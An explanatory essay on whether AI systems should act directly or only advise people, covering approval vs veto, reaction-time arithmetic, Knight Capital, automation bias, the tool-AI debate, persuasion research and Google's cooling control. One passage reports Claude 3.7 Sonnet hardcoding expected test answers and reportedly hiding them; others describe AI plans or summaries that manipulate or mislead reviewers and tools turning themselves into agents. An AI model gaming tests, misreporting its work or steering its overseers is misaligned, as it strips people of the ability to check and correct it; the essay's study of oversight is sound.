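# Should AI systems carry out their own plans, or should people? Speed, volume of work and human control

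## What acting directly means, and why speed and volume matter

An AI system can act directly by carrying out its own plan, or it can hand the plan to a person to approve or carry out. Acting directly lets the system respond faster and get through more work. Involving a person gives them a chance to stop a mistake, provided they have the time and attention to notice it. Hospitals, airlines, armed forces and software companies have made different choices between these arrangements.

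Engineers asked the same question about machines long before AI. In 1951, Paul Fitts and colleagues called for enough data on human performance to compare people and machines task by task. Jamieson and Skraaning revisit that work in their 2018 essay, *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, and think that most of those data still do not exist.

### From advice to direct action

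In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) uses parking a car, an everyday job that allows every arrangement, to classify the ways a person can step in. A driver who parks by hand checks the situation and corrects the steering or speed every 100 to 500 milliseconds. The car may also have a computer that can work out the path into the space.

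With *human execution*, the computer only recommends. A screen shows when and how far to turn the wheel, and the driver turns it. With *approval before action*, the computer can steer and brake, but it waits for the driver to press a button before each movement. Both keep a *human in the loop*, meaning that nothing happens until a person acts or approves.

Under *supervision with veto*, which engineers often call "human on the loop", the car parks itself while the driver watches and can stop it, for instance if children walk past. If the driver walks away instead, the car parks by *direct execution*, meaning that no person acts or approves between the choice of a movement and the movement itself. Bystanders then depend on *limits set in advance*, which people choose and a machine enforces at the moment of action. These might be a top speed of 5 km/h and a brake that engages when the sensors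 register anything within half a metre.

A car with a human in the loop waits for the driver's approval, so it stands still when the driver's attention wanders. If the driver has only a veto, the car keeps moving, and the veto protects no one while the driver isn't watching.

In *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, Hobbs and Li (2023) match the level of human control over aircraft and spacecraft to the pace of the work. They consider human approval suitable for separate decisions with long gaps between them, such as planning a trajectory. Supervision makes more sense where people may be too slow and not every decision needs approval, and full independence may suit a craft that cannot communicate regularly with its operator. They also describe run time assurance, a technique in which one machine enforces limits on another. A monitor that engineers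 fully understand checks each output of a controller too complex to verify, such as a neural network, and changes any output that would break a safety constraint.

### Control beforehand and control in the moment

Someone who sets a machine's limits in advance is also controlling it. Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, call this *prior control* and contrast it with *realtime control*, which a person exercises while the problem is happening. Prior control gives people time to think, but they know less about the situation that will arise. In realtime control, a person can know more about the situation if the information reaches them, but they may not have time to think it through.

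Herrmann's parking example shows what prior control can miss. A driver sees that the car is about to roll onto the unprotected soil around a tree. If the people who set the limits didn't think about tree roots, no limit forbids this, and the sensors may not register soft earth as an obstacle. Someone present can briefly take the wheel, or stand between the car and the tree so that the sensors detect an obstacle.

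It is also hard to say how much a person has decided in advance. Van Diggelen and colleagues argue that a guided torpedo only carries out a decision that people made at launch. A naval mine that explodes when it recognises a ship's acoustic signature leaves more to the machine, and an unmanned boat that neutralises whatever it classifies as a threat leaves even more. They find no clear boundary along this spectrum, and recommend deciding as much as possible beforehand while keeping the means to adjust the plan at the last minute.

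### Reaction time

According to van Diggelen and colleagues, armed forces want autonomous machines for at least three reasons: radio links fail, events can move too fast for a remote operator, and there may be more machines than operators. Speed and number also matter outside the military, and both can be described with simple arithmetic.

*Reaction time* is the time from an event to the completed response. It is a sum, and the response comes soon enough only if

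noticing + passing on + deciding + acting < time available.

Suppose a car is reversing at 5 km/h, about 1.4 metres a second, when a child steps out two metres behind it. The car will reach the child in about 1.4 seconds. If the owner is supervising on a phone, the video might take 0.3 seconds to arrive, noticing the child 0.6, deciding what to do 0.5, and pressing "stop" and braking 0.4. That adds up to 1.8 seconds, so the car hits the child even though the owner did everything right. An automatic brake that needs 0.3 seconds would stop the car in time.

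These figures are invented, but they show that designers can often change the right-hand side as well, for example by slowing the machine down to give a person time to intervene. At 3 km/h, the machine takes 2.4 seconds to cover the same two metres, and the owner's veto works again.

### Knight Capital: what a minute cost

Some harms grow for as long as they continue. On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of faulty trading software. The software was conventional code, not AI, but it executed its orders directly. These details come from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

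Knight's router broke each customer order into smaller orders and sent those to the exchanges. In late July a technician copied new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and some of the new orders carried the setting that switched it on. The function had originally counted the shares traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the code without retesting the function. So on 1 August the server kept sending orders to the exchanges after it had filled the customers' orders.

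In about 45 minutes, Knight's router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 397 million shares. The $460 million loss averages about $10.2 million a minute, or $170,000 a second. The loss came from shares Knight never meant to hold and did not build up evenly, but at the average rate, disconnecting the router after five minutes would have saved roughly $400 million.

Knight did have people watching. From 8:01 that morning, almost an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails identifying the error. Knight had not designed those messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Once trading began, senior staff noticed fairly quickly that large positions were building up in one account, but they took much longer to decide what to do. The monitoring screen did not display the account limits and lagged when volume was high, and staff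 could not quickly tell where the positions were coming from. They had no procedure for when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. While the orders kept flowing, they tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function on those servers too.

The account had a gross position limit of $2 million, but no automatic control enforced it. By the end, Knight had net purchases of about $3.5 billion in some stocks and net sales of about $3.15 billion in others. If the positions had grown at an even pace, they would have passed $2 million in less than a second. An automatic stop at that limit could have ended the episode before anyone had read the screen. A market access rule already required brokers to have such controls, and the SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty against Knight in its first enforcement action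 under the rule.

### Bandwidth

Knight's staff had one fault to deal with. A person who approves actions one by one may face a different shortage, of *bandwidth*, which is the number of actions people or machines can decide on and carry out in a given time.

An AI *agent* is a system that uses tools to take a sequence of actions, such as running commands or sending messages. Suppose an agent proposes 200 actions an hour, and a person needs 30 seconds to review each one carefully. Reviewing an hour of the agent's work would take 100 minutes, so one reviewer could not keep up.

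If an AI system proposes 200 actions an hour and a reviewer needs 30 seconds to check each one, the reviewer can check only 120. The reviewer can skim all 200 at 18 seconds each, let the other 80 through unseen, or leave them in a queue. After an eight-hour day, the queue would hold 640 actions, which would take more than five hours to review. Attention also declines when people approve a long run of mostly harmless requests (approval fatigue), so a 30-second check late in the day may be less effective than one in the morning.

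Hiring a second reviewer lets people keep up with the volume of actions, at least on average, but it doesn't shorten reaction time, because each action still waits for somebody to read it. Conversely, one reviewer who answers within seconds may be quick enough for any single action but unable to keep up with the total number.

### When approval is worth the delay

A simple rule puts these quantities together. It is an illustration and comes from no published source. Human approval pays when

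chance that an action is harmful × size of the harm × extra share of harmful actions the person catches > extra cost of delay.

The "extra share" is the percentage of all harmful actions that an automatic check misses but a human reviewer catches. If a filter stops 80 of every 100 harmful actions, its *miss rate*, the share of harmful actions it lets through, is 20%. If a reviewer then catches half of the remaining 20, the extra share is 10%. Even a diligent reviewer adds nothing if they catch only what the filter has already stopped.

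If one action in 1,000 is harmful and each harmful action costs $10,000, approval is worth 0.001 × $10,000 × 0.10 = $1 per action. Half a minute of a reviewer's time at $60 an hour costs $0.50, so approval is worthwhile if the delay costs less than the remaining $0.50. If a harmful action costs only $1,000, approval is worth $0.10, and the firm would do better to improve the filter. If it costs $1 million, approval is worth $100, and a second reviewer may also be worth paying for.

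The rule ignores good actions that a reviewer wrongly refuses, and repairs that make matters worse, as at Knight. For rare disasters, nobody knows the first number well enough to multiply by it. Some harms, such as a death, have no price that everyone would accept. Competition may also push people out of the process even where, by the rule, they should stay.

Accountability is also missing, and giving a person the formal power to approve decisions does not guarantee it. Van Diggelen and colleagues warn against handing a decision to someone who has too little time or information to make it, such as a passenger in a self-driving car who suddenly has to take over on a motorway. That person was never really in control but becomes a scapegoat for a design fault.

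### What happens to people who mostly watch

The extra share is probably the easiest term to get wrong, because it depends on the machine the person is checking. *Automation bias* is people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. They follow wrong advice, or overlook a problem because no alarm went off. They can also lose what psychologists call situation awareness, a working grasp of what is going on and what is likely to happen next. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review of the field, calls it a conundrum that the more reliable automation becomes, the less likely its supervisor is to notice critical information and intervene effectively.

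The main quantitative evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis led by Linda Onnasch. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe its design in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, their 2020 reply to critics. The meta-analysis pooled 18 studies that each compared different degrees of automation. The degree rises as the machine takes over more of a job, from gathering information, to analysing it, to choosing an action, to carrying that action out. The team ranked the degrees within each study, ranked the results, and correlated the two rankings on a scale from −1 to +1.

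More automation went with better routine performance (an average correlation of +0.51), somewhat lower workload and poorer awareness. When the automation broke down and people had to do the task by hand, those who had relied on more of it did worse (−0.34, from nine studies). The team calls this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

The damage was greatest when the machine went from analysing information to choosing the action. In studies where it did so, the correlation between automation and performance after a breakdown was −0.90, although that number appears to rest on just two experiments. If the finding holds, it weakens the case for relying on human approval before action, because the machine still chooses the action and the person only accepts or rejects it.

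Leaving the last step to a person may still help. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014), a computer located and identified targets while the pilot controlled weapon release. These pilots responded faster on a monitoring task than pilots under full automation.

Newer work supports the same conclusion, at least for beginners. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, had 204 students direct simulated air traffic. For half of them, software highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student decided whether to intervene. For the other half, the software resolved the conflicts itself. In both groups the software missed six of 30 conflicts, and the students who had been making their own decisions resolved those faster.

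Researchers disagree about whether any of this applies to experts. Jamieson and Skraaning point out that only four of the 18 studies in the meta-analysis used anyone other than students. Only one of those four, a study of working air traffic controllers, measured how people coped after a breakdown, and it found no effect. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they then reported an experiment with licensed crews in a full nuclear power plant simulator. The crews' situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, and their handling of failures did not get worse.

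Wickens and colleagues, who are defending their own result, reply that this was not a proper test. In the simulator, a valve in the plant failed while the software assisting the crew kept working. That seems a strong objection, since one would expect working software to help people find a broken valve. They add that the experiment measured whether crews knew which readings mattered, not whether they knew what the readings were, and that eight crews per condition may be too few to reveal a difference. Even so, they concede that the evidence for complex settings "remains ambiguous". In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe et al. put expert participants through a complex simulation and report that the results support some of the laboratory findings.

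The lumberjack effect is reasonably well supported for people with a few hours' training on a simulated task, but unsettled for professionals. An organisation that relies on an expert to approve a machine's choices therefore cannot use this literature to estimate the extra share of bad recommendations the expert will miss. It would have to measure that itself, for example by mixing known bad recommendations in with the real ones and counting how many the expert stops.

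## The proposal that AI should only advise

One way to keep people involved is to build AI systems that can't act. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed this in 2011 and 2012. His *tool AI* would inform and recommend, and people would carry out the recommendations they accepted. This would apply to every task, including those the machine could do far better than any person.

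In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) assessed a charity concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that matches or exceeds people at most kinds of thinking. The charity hoped to specify a goal so carefully that people could safely let such a machine pursue it. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90%, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument that the goal was safe. He thought complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way.

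### A planner that stops before acting

His model was Google Maps. It scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another. The software plans routes far better than the driver does, but only the driver controls the car.

Write D for the data the system already has, and P for whatever the user wants to maximise. A tool and an agent both start by computing

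A = the action with the highest predicted P, given D.

A tool then displays action A, along with its likely effects and the best alternatives, while an agent executes A. Programmers can choose between the two if they can write the calculation as a separate step, which Karnofsky believed was possible in nearly all modern software.

Karnofsky set this out as a few lines of code in an edited exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and co-founder of Skype (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). The program first works out from the user's request what counts as a good result. It then goes through a fixed list of possible actions, predicts the outcome of each one, and scores that outcome. The last line of code reports the action with the best score.

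An AI that only advises is appealing because nobody has to give it the right goal at the first attempt. If the top-ranked action is terrible, the user can see that and rewrite the question. Karnofsky also saw no reason to expect a program to deceive its users if its only instructions are to calculate and display results. It might rank the wrong option first, but that would be an ordinary error, like a map route that includes a closed road.

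Some readers objected that a planner must gather data, which is a kind of action. Karnofsky replied that the tool would treat its data as fixed and could recommend collecting more. Programmers might also allow it a few simple, safe ways of fetching information, and stop requiring human checks on particular steps once experience showed that those steps worked. His proposal therefore leaves some room for AI to act within limits set in advance.

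He told Tallinn that a tool would be enormously dangerous, because it would help its users get whatever they wanted. The proposal protects against a machine's mistakes only if its users mean well and can recognise those mistakes.

### Plans that people cannot judge

In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2012), the Institute's best-known researcher, doubts that users could judge advice from a machine that reasons far better than they do as well as drivers, who know roads, can judge a route. He gives the example of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which could recommend a pawn move based on a search through billions of possible continuations. Similarly, a system might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, but no one could confirm just by thinking about it that the protein would fold as predicted.

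Advanced chess, in which people play with a computer's help, also offers some evidence about how the value of human checks can change. The writer Gwern Branwen describes its history in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players helped a good deal by choosing among the computer's suggestions. From around 2007, human checks came to do harm, as victories increasingly came from human mistakes that the opposing computer could exploit, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

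The best reply is that checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Yudkowsky himself mentions that it took decades of research to produce a program that can solve any Rubik's Cube in at most 20 moves. Anyone can check one of its solutions by turning a cube. Similarly, a laboratory can make the protein and see how it folds, even if no one there understands why the sequence works.

This reply applies only to plans that people can easily test, or try on a small scale and then abandon. A player can't take back a chess move, and a change to a country's whole banking system may have different effects from a trial at one bank. In such cases, the user is relying on the machine's explanation.

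### What a summary can leave out

A plan for anything large would run to thousands of steps, so its users would read a summary. In *Tools versus agents* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, argues that writing a good summary is nearly the whole problem. He points out that a catastrophic plan wouldn't be labelled catastrophic. It would consist of instructions to run an algorithm, fund a laboratory and send an e-mail to a politician.

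Someone has to specify what makes a summary good. If the test is whether people will later agree that the summary was good, a plan that alters their minds so that they agree would pass. If designers write a more objective test but forget to include something people value, such as their autonomy, the summary can fail to mention that people would lose it. Users can't solve this by comparing rival summaries, because they don't know the plan behind each one. Armstrong thinks practice on small problems and spot checks would help, but not much.

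Karnofsky argues in defence that a tool has no stake in which plan the user picks. That is true only if the system ignores the user's reaction when it scores its options. Yudkowsky borrows an example in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the system replies that the patient will die soon. If the patient believes this and commits suicide, the disease is gone at no cost. A system that scores the effects of its own messages could rank that reply first, while one that scores only treatments and then describes them would never consider it.

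Designers can therefore avoid this failure in principle, but current methods make it difficult. Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, so the score includes the user's reaction.

An AI can give a misleading report without superhuman intelligence. In *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, critics of the tool view at If Anyone Builds It quote Anthropic's own documentation for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model. When the model had to write programs that passed a set of tests, it occasionally wrote the expected answers into the code instead of solving the problem. Some users reported that it also hid these shortcuts in other files. A user who read only that the tests had passed would have approved the work.

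### When the best plan is to let the AI act

When a user asks an AI system for the best way to reach a goal with the resources at hand, the system itself is one of those resources. Armstrong, in *Tools want to become agents* (2014), argues that for almost any goal the most effective plan would be to turn the system into an agent and give it that goal. This plan looks better as the system becomes more capable. This step needn't be explicit in the plan. The plan might turn the system into an agent as a side effect of something complicated, or lead people to consult the system so often that they end up following its advice in everything.

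Several readers were unconvinced. One pointed out that a request for the way to Tunbridge Wells doesn't produce directions to Timbuktu, and that a system told to do something finite and stop should stop. Armstrong answered that a system can stop after suggesting a plan, and the plan can still turn it into an agent. He acknowledged that he had shown this only for a toy case, and that it was unclear how far it applies to real systems.

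Karnofsky's code suggests a better defence, because the program chooses from a fixed list of actions and its programmers can leave "give this system control" off the list. This works for a route planner, whose actions are all turns on roads. It works less well for a system that may recommend any software, because a person can't easily tell which programs would hand over control once they run.

Tallinn made a simpler objection that doesn't require the system to suggest anything. A person could add a short "master" program that repeatedly asks the tool for the best action and carries it out. His example was a program that keeps asking which data to send over the internet in order to reduce atmospheric oxygen. Karnofsky agreed that adding such a loop would probably be trivial. This seems the more serious problem, because one impatient or malicious user is enough to cause it.

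Even Armstrong thinks that a tool is slightly safer than an agent. He imagines a plan that begins by killing Abdul, then Beatrice, then Claude. An agent could work through the list, while people following a tool's instructions would become suspicious after the first deaths and stop. He adds that a system taking this into account would favour plans that people wouldn't want to stop until it was too late. Having people carry out plans still protects against those whose harm shows early.

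### Whether advice can overpower the person who acts

An AI that can only advise may still decide what happens if it can persuade people to follow its advice. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how persuasive current systems are, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI system or a person without being told which, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who chose the issues in advance, had about eight hours of paid preparation each and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 percentage points further than a control chat about a neutral topic. The AI systems moved it 4.6 points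 further still.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or to a professional canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with a control chat, talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and talking to a canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

Most of AI's advantage seems to come from writing more and replying faster. The AI systems wrote 294 words per message and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its lead over debaters who had since had extra coaching fell from 4.1 points to zero, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds. Inaccurate claims were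 about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart.

None of this shows that a system could get a harmful plan past a reviewer. The researchers had instructed the AI to persuade, which isn't what Karnofsky's tool does. The participants were giving opinions on public policy or parting with up to a pound. They weren't engineers checking a design they would be responsible for, and they couldn't consult a colleague overnight. AI's lead over the human persuaders was also somewhat smaller among participants who already knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points against 7.0. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

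But an effect that fades later doesn't help a reviewer who must decide today whether to approve a plan. The experiment with slower AI suggests limiting how much an AI adviser can write and how quickly. The adviser would then lose its advantage over a skilled human advocate, but it could still be as persuasive as one.

Software can influence people without arguing with them. Gwern notes that many drivers follow the routes their navigation software gives them, and that their combined choices can make traffic in an area much worse. Each driver is free to refuse the route, but none of them sees or approves the combined effect, so the software has some control over the city's traffic even though it only suggests routes.

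### Competition and Amdahl's law

Karnofsky expected advanced AI to run as a tool because he thought most software did. Yudkowsky thought this impression came from looking only at the software people see. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mix without anyone's approval. In his view, programmers usually leave people out because human advice is too much trouble to get or adds too little.

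Gwern develops this into an argument about competition. It rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a process gains when one part of it gets faster. If that part takes a share p of the total time and becomes s times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose a machine takes 30 seconds to prepare a decision and a person takes 30 seconds to approve it. If the machine becomes ten times faster, the whole process becomes only 1.8 times faster. If the machine becomes 100 times faster, the process becomes 1.98 times faster. Even an instantaneous machine would only double the speed, because the person would still take 30 seconds to approve each decision.

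The same arithmetic shows why the temptation to remove the person grows as the machine improves:

| Machine's time | Person's time | Total | Gain in speed from removing the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 60 seconds | 2 times |
| 3 seconds | 30 seconds | 33 seconds | 11 times |
| 0.3 seconds | 30 seconds | 30.3 seconds | 101 times |

A firm that wouldn't drop human review to work twice as fast might drop it to work a hundred times faster, even if the machine makes more mistakes on its own. Gwern applies this argument to high-frequency trading, where firms compete over tiny fractions of a second, and says it makes Knight Capital's losses unsurprising.

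The argument is strongest when the person's part takes up much of the total time and being first matters. Many useful tasks aren't like that. If researchers spend two days reading an AI system's list of drug candidates and then six years running trials, removing the two days would shorten the work by about 0.1%, so an AI that only advises would be nearly as useful here as one that acts.

Amdahl's law also applies only to the time each decision takes. If a firm cares only about volume, it can get past the limit by hiring more reviewers, as long as their wages are less than the mistakes they catch would have cost.

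### Learning by acting

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, not just faster. An agent can do anything a tool can, since it can always limit itself to giving advice. An agent with enough experience to learn when to hold back should therefore perform as well as a tool if acting never helps, and better if it sometimes does.

Acting helps a system learn because it can choose what to find out. For example, a material might crack above some unknown temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees. A system that can order its own tests starts at 500 degrees and tries 750 next if the sample survives. Each test halves the remaining range, so ten tests divide it by 1,024 and find the threshold to within one degree. A system that must learn from tests at random temperatures would need roughly a thousand or more for the same precision.

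Choice matters even more when success is rare. Gwern gives the example of a robot arm learning to grip. A collection of random arm movements would probably contain no successful grips, so a system that only studied them would have nothing to learn from. A robot that can try a movement, see how close it came and adjust will improve. Records of skilled human work have a related gap. They contain few examples of the worst mistakes because experts avoid them, so a system that learned only from these records may fail badly in unfamiliar situations.

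Gwern's argument is strong on training, but it bears less on who should carry out the final plan. Many of the "actions" Gwern lists take place inside a computer, such as deciding which part of an image to examine or which example to study next. Karnofsky could accept all of these. AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, began by predicting human players' moves and became superhuman by playing against itself. A program trained this way can still display its move and let a person place the stone.

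When nobody can simulate a problem well enough, someone has to act in the real world. Even then, people can run the experiments that the system recommends and report the results, though the system then learns only as fast as they work. This adds little delay if the experiment is a chemical reaction that takes a week, but if a robot needs a million attempts at gripping, a person who spent 10 seconds approving each one would need almost four months without a break.

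### What can hold competition back

Gwern accepts that law, unusual circumstances and fear of rare disasters "may slow or stop the adoption" of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to continue. Some of these obstacles are much stronger than others.

A law that requires human approval applies to every competitor in its territory, so no firm there loses business to a local rival by obeying it. The law doesn't bind foreign rivals, which is why the argument from competition is hardest to answer in war. A legal duty to keep a person involved also doesn't ensure that the person has time to think. Gwern describes the US Air Force as struggling to find enough pilots to oversee its drones, and sees signs that the workload was turning their oversight into a formality.

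Liability makes a firm pay for the harm it causes, which gives it a reason to keep any reviewer who prevents more harm than the delay costs. But a firm can't pay out more than it owns, so liability is weakest for the largest harms. Liability also works only if firms see the danger. Knight Capital bore its own trading loss, so it had a strong financial reason to install an automatic stop beforehand, but it hadn't done so.

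The best reason to keep a person involved is to prevent rare disasters that the person could catch, but competition does little to reward this precaution. Suppose a firm cuts its costs by removing its reviewers, and as a result runs a 1% risk each year of a ruinous accident. After five years, about 95 out of 100 such firms would have had no accident. They would have undercut their cautious rivals the whole time, and their record would seem to prove that reviewers were unnecessary.

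Richard Ngo, in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), reaches a similar conclusion about a more modest restriction. Developers could run an advanced system on secure hardware and let it take only actions that people had approved in advance, such as answering questions. Ngo considers this significantly safer but unlikely in a competitive market. He finds it more plausible that almost everyone will have an AGI assistant on their phone. He accepts that governments and companies could agree on restrictions, which he thinks would be easier if AI developed over decades and if weaker systems misbehaved in ways that made the danger obvious.

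So far the market has moved towards agents, as Gwern and Ngo expected. If Anyone Builds It quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicting in January 2025 that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year, and notes that Microsoft built its 2025 developer conference around them. Google had already gone from taking an AI's advice on cooling its data centres to letting the AI control the cooling directly. This counts against Karnofsky's expectation that AI would be built as a tool by default, though it does not refute his claim that tools are safer. It also means that anyone who wants tools will need some way of restraining those who build agents.

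### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, and his colleagues returned to the idea in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world from observations and have no goals to pursue in it. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would keep track of uncertainty, so when several theories fit the data, the answer would reflect all of them rather than only the most convincing one.

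Unlike Karnofsky's tool, a Scientist AI needn't recommend a plan. It could report how likely something is and leave people to decide what to do. This avoids some of Armstrong's difficulties with summaries, because a probability is short and people can check many such forecasts against what later happens. They can't do this for a catastrophe that has never occurred, so a wrong probability may seem as credible as a right one.

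Bengio and colleagues also suggest using the system as a guardrail for agents that other people build. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm, and software would block the action if that probability exceeded a limit. People would set that limit beforehand rather than approve each action, so the check could run at machine speed. This partly answers the argument from competition. It also makes persuasion less of a worry, because the estimate goes to a program, not a person.

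The guardrail removes the human judgement that the original proposal was meant to preserve. Its designers must define harm well enough for a machine to estimate it, and the guardrail will let through any kind of harm they forget to include. Tallinn's objection also applies, because someone could connect the same predictor to a loop that uses it to find effective actions rather than to detect dangerous ones.

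The limit also has to account for how many actions an agent takes. A chance of harm of one in 100,000 may be acceptable for a single action, but an agent that took a million such actions a day would cause harm about ten times daily, even though each action was within the limit.

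## Data-centre cooling at Google: from advice to direct control

In 2016 Google had an AI system that worked much like Karnofsky's tool AI. It recommended settings for the cooling equipment in a data centre, and human operators vetted and applied them. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had developed it with Google's data-centre team. By August 2018 a successor was applying its own settings, so Google has used AI for the same job under both arrangements.

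Pumps, chillers and cooling towers carry the servers' heat out of the building. A chiller is a large refrigerator for water, and a cooling tower releases the heat outdoors. Running the towers harder uses more electricity but sends cooler water to the chillers, which then use less. The best balance changes with the weather and the load on the servers, and differs from site to site.

### What the operators wanted

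Evans and Gao (2016) describe the advisory system in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*. DeepMind trained one group of neural networks on past readings from thousands of sensors to predict how efficiently the building would use energy. Two more groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that software could keep the recommendations within the plant's operating limits before operators received them.

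*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that Google's data-centre operators found the AI system's recommendations useful and learned new practices from them, such as spreading the cooling load across more machines instead of fewer. But the operators said that applying the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and they asked whether Google could get similar savings without the manual work.

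The operators complained about how much work it took to apply the advisory system's recommendations. The system that replaced it updates its settings every five minutes, or 288 times a day. Suppose an operator needs two minutes to check and enter each set. That comes to 9.6 hours of work a day, or $576 at $60 an hour. If the system saves $1,000 a day, the operator's time costs more than half of that. Applying one set an hour would take only 48 minutes a day, but the settings would lag behind changes in the weather and the load.

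Dan Fuenffinger, one of the operators, made a similar point in VentureBeat's *Google puts AI in charge of data center cooling systems* (2018), saying that automation allowed "more granular actions at greater frequency, while making fewer mistakes".

### The five-minute cycle

Under direct control, each cycle has four steps:

1. Software in the cloud takes a snapshot of the cooling system from thousands of sensors.
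2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect future energy use and temperature.
3. The system discards actions that would break a safety limit and picks those that should use the least energy.
4. The local control system at the data centre checks the chosen actions against its own limits, then carries them out.

Operators can switch the system off at any time, so this is supervision with veto. Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards. They don't explain the purpose of every one, but it is usually clear from the design.

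| Safeguard | Error it should catch |
|---|---|
| The AI estimates its own uncertainty and drops actions it has little confidence in | A bad prediction, for instance in unfamiliar weather |
| Two layers of checks, one in the cloud and one on site | An unsafe setting that one check misses |
| Constant communication between the cloud and the plant | A lost connection that leaves old instructions in force |
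| Continuous monitoring of the safety limits | A setting that seemed safe but pushes the plant past a limit |
| Automatic switch to a neutral state after a violation | A violation that continues while people work out what to do |
| Smooth transfer during that switch | A sudden jump in settings that disturbs the equipment |
| Conventional control rules as a backup | A plant with nothing controlling it once the AI is off |
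| Human override, which outranks any AI action | A problem that the automatic checks don't recognise |

The two layers of checks help most if they fail for different reasons. If each missed 1% of unsafe settings and their errors were unrelated, one unsafe setting in 10,000 would get past both. But if both relied on the same faulty thermometer, they could miss the same settings, and the second check would add little.

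The backup rules should also reduce the lumberjack effect. When an operator switches off Google's AI, conventional software takes over, so the operator doesn't have to run the plant by hand. Operators still have to notice that something is wrong, but they don't need to stay practised at balancing pumps against chillers.

### Why the savings can't settle the question

Google said that the advisory system cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%. For direct control, it reported an improvement of 12% at launch, rising to about 30% over nine months. The two systems' figures measure different things, so the ten-point gap between 40% and 30% doesn't show that removing the operators reduced the savings.

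The "up to 40%" reduction in cooling energy was a best result, from a live data centre where engineers turned the recommendations on and off. The later figures compare energy used per unit of cooling with a historical baseline from before the AI took control. That baseline may include improvements operators had learned from the advisory system. Weather also affects the comparison, because the nine months covered several seasons and cooling takes less energy when the air is cold. If the improvement rose steadily from 12% to 30%, the average over the period was about 21%.

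Google had also confined the new system to a narrower range of settings. Gamble and Gao acknowledge that this gave up some savings in exchange for safety, and they planned to widen the range later. One would expect tighter limits to reduce savings whether a person or the system applies the settings.

The savings are also smaller as a share of the whole building's energy. Evans and Gao equate the 40% with a 15% cut in overhead, the energy used for anything other than computing. If a site uses 20 units of overhead for every 100 units of computing, a 15% cut lowers the overhead to 17 units and the site's total energy use by 2.5%.

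All these figures come from Google, which has published no controlled comparison of advice and direct control. In *Lack of trust will hinder adoption of AI-based controls*, Smolaks (2025), an analyst at the Uptime Institute, which studies the data-centre industry, writes that advice can't save as much as full automation, though it can build operators' confidence. This is plausible given the operators' workload, but Smolaks gives no measurements. A fair test would alternate advice and direct control at one site, with the same AI and limits.

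### Trials in ordinary buildings

DeepMind and Google later ran two trials with alternating days, but these compared direct AI control with a conventional rule-based controller from Trane Technologies, which supplies building-management systems. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes the trials, which used reinforcement learning, a method in which a system learns from the results of its actions. One trial took place at a university, and the other in a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

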